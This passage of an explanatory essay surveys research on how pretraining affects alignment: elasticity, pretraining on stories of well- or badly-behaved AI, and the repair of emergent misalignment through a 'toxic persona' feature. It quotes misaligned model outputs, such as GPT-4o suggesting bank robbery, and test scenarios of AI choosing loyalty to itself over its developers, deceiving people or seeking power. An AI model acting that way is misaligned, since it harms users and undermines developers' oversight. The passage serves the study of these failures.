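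The result from Yao and colleagues is easier to reconcile with the findings of Lowe and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Yao and colleagues compared starting from a private language with no preparation, while Lowe and colleagues compared it with starting from human data. A private language can be better than no preparation and still be a worse start than human language. Yao and colleagues also measured how well the models learned human language, not whether any private usage remained.

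Picture games can also help when human language comes first. In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Zhou and Liu (2022) took a model that had already learned many languages from text and trained it further with a communication game. In all four languages they tested, it then translated better than a standard method that uses no translated examples.

### The pull of pretraining

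A language model usually learns from human text first, in a stage called pretraining, and sees far more of it than the agents in these games did. Developers later train the model on a much smaller dataset to make it safe and helpful, a step known as alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that pretraining has a lasting influence, and that further training after alignment tends to return the model to its pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

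The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives the next word a probability of p, storing that word takes −log₂ p bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training on a text makes its words more probable, so storing them takes fewer bits. A model of limited size cannot compress everything equally well, so it saves the most space overall by compressing the largest dataset best.

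Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new data. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the older datasets less well. Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the two rates of decline are related by

decline on D₂ ≈ c · ( |D₁| / |D₂| ) · decline on D₁,

where |D| is the size of a dataset and c is a constant. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the new data should do damage to alignment that is thousands of times greater. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, where the weak one stretches much further.

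The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets as one pool. In real training, the model learns from them one after another, and the last has an outsized influence. If pooling described real models accurately, alignment data that made up one part in 10,000 would determine only about 0.01% of a model's choices wherever it disagreed with pretraining, and alignment would barely work. So the theorem gives a reason to expect some pull towards pretraining, but it is a poor guide to its strength.

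The researchers also ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset and saved three versions along the way. They then trained later versions on text written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on text written by later ones. Training loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier versions' text in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The difference was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two directions used different texts, and the earlier versions' text may have been easier to predict.

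The other experiment tested what Ji and colleagues call rebound. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were film reviews in one case and safe or unsafe answers in the other. Models that had seen more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of the other models. The decline slowed after the initial drop.

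Rebound was stronger in larger models, among versions of Qwen with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama trained on 3 trillion tokens than in those trained on 2 trillion. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the proposed explanation that more alignment takes the model further from its stable pretrained state, which increases the force pulling it back.

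The negative examples taught the unwanted behaviour directly, so learning from them could explain part of this without any pull from pretraining. Larger models may learn faster. Training on neutral text would separate the two explanations better. Ji and colleagues do cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened models' safety training.

Elasticity could help correct language drift, even though it seems bad for safety. If a model learned ordinary English from trillions of words and odd English from a short final stage of training, elasticity would pull it towards ordinary English, and a small amount of human data might be enough to bring it back. Elasticity would hinder the correction if machines had written much of the pretraining text, or if the later training had been very long. Ji and colleagues tested sentiment and safety, so it is still a guess whether conventions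 behave the same way.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested directly whether something a model learns in pretraining survives later training. They wanted to know whether models behave worse because they have read so much about dangerous AI. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

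- one trained on ordinary web text;
- one trained on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed;
- one had extra documents in which AI systems behave badly, making up about 1% of its training text;
- one had the same amount of extra text in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well.

Language models wrote the extra documents, which took the form of news articles, research papers, stories and so on.

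To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 two-choice questions based on texts about AI safety. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the new system loyal to its developers or to itself. The extra documents covered situations from about two thirds of the questions but none from the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any further training.

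| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it extended to situations they did not cover. The effect of the documents about bad behaviour was smaller and limited to the situations they covered.

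Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. That gap of 25 percentage points was roughly 70% of the 36-point gap before the further training. The comparison between the gaps is approximate, because the earlier test did not include the instruction.

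After the further training, the effect of the harmful documents was gone, and the model that had read them chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. However, in some versions where the harmful documents came near the end of pretraining, the model was still worse after the further training.

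Adding the good documents late also worked well. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% or so of pretraining, the model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% when they spread about ten times as many documents throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without pretraining a new model. In general, the documents changed the pretrained model more when they came later, which does not fit the simple view that the earliest lessons last longest.

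The further training also did little to target these dispositions. Its safety examples mostly dealt with users who ask for harmful content, whereas the test was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The model with the good documents got slightly worse during this training. The experiment shows that a disposition can survive a lot of training on other subjects, but not how well it would survive examples chosen to change it. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind and did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

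In this study, human-written text made the models worse, while machine-written text improved them. Human writing about AI includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Training on more human text brings a model closer to what people write, but people do not always want a model to act like the AI they write about.

### A repair with 120 examples

Bad behaviour that a model picks up in a short final stage of training can be very easy to remove. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that GPT-4o, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

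OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an attempt to repair a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The researchers trained it on secure code, four examples at a time, and reported that misaligned answers fell to 0% after 30 steps. Those steps used 120 examples, one fiftieth of the number that had caused the problem. The accompanying paper gives the final rate as 0.1%, which it attributes to a single ambiguous answer.

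The researchers tested the repair with 44 questions on subjects that none of the repair examples covered, such as health, dangerous activities and what the model would do as ruler of the world. Repairing the model with correct health advice instead of secure code also largely worked, with only 0.5% of the answers still misaligned after 35 steps.

The repair was less complete on a wider set of 179 questions. Every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also kept more of its habit of writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

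This resembles the ten-word code, where a correction fixed the words it covered but not the others. But here the model's bad behaviour in other areas seems to have had a common cause. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, often with a recognisable theme. They found one that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and called it the toxic persona feature. It became more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

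Later studies found similar controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and adjusting such features in misaligned models brought the rate back to near its original level. The researchers traced these features to web pages about villains and domination, which suggests that the character came from pretraining and that fine-tuning only made it more prominent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that other features had become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them also realigned the models.

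If 6,000 bad examples mainly strengthen a tendency that the model already had, a few good ones can weaken it again. A few examples probably can't correct a private vocabulary, because each word has its own arbitrary meaning, and learning that one is wrong teaches the model little about the others. On this view, the difficulty of a late correction depends more on how many separate things the model has to relearn than on how bad the behaviour looks. A general tendency to write tersely might be easy to reverse, but hundreds of private word meanings would not be. No experiment described here compares the two directly.

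Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment, not to all bad behaviour. They also did not report whether the repaired model stayed repaired during further training. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment from narrow bad data, even though the resulting disposition had survived two million ordinary conversations.

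Even so, the toxic persona feature sometimes stayed above its original level after the model was repaired. Training on health advice reduced the feature only partway, although the model's answers looked almost normal. In a separate test, the feature rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the model still gave no misaligned answers. A developer who judges a correction only by the model's answers could therefore miss a problem that more training might bring out.

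### Human data and its substitutes

Few of these corrections came from people. People wrote the captions in Lowe and colleagues' image game, and the Wikipedia articles and final captions that Yao and colleagues used. Programs supplied the target language in the object game and in the study by Lovering and Pavlick. GPT-4o wrote the secure code and the health advice that repaired the misaligned models, and another copy of GPT-4o graded the results.

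The studies with human data trained models to imitate it. None of them asked people to judge the outputs of a model that had gone through RLAIF, self-play or pretraining on synthetic text, then trained the model on those judgements and measured how many it needed. The figure of 120 examples is therefore not an estimate of how much human feedback it would take to correct such a model.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on text written by people, though not to repair the model. They used ten datasets of mathematics, computer code and answers to general questions, some containing good work and others containing mistakes. After only five to ten training steps, both kinds could make the model incoherent, and some of its incoherent answers were also misaligned. For example, when a user said a neighbour kept walking on the lawn, a model trained on ordinary Python code advised the user to urinate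 on it every morning "to assert dominance".

The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, so Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause, that the text was too unlike what GPT-4o would have written. To check, they had GPT-4o rewrite four of the datasets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes were hard to notice, but models trained on the rewritten versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. If this explanation is right, human examples have a drawback that machine-written ones do not, and it could be greater for a model that has drifted further from human writing.

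Human text also made an existing problem worse. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, and 7% of its answers to the test questions were already misaligned. Training it further on harmless human data, or on examples of cheating in programming tests, as much as tripled that share. Most of the additional misaligned answers were of the same kinds as before.

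RLHF might avoid some of this disruption, because people choose between answers the model wrote itself, so the model never has to imitate unfamiliar text. But raters can only favour human usage that still appears in those answers. If a model has stopped using a word in its human sense, raters will not see that sense, and someone will have to write an example of it.
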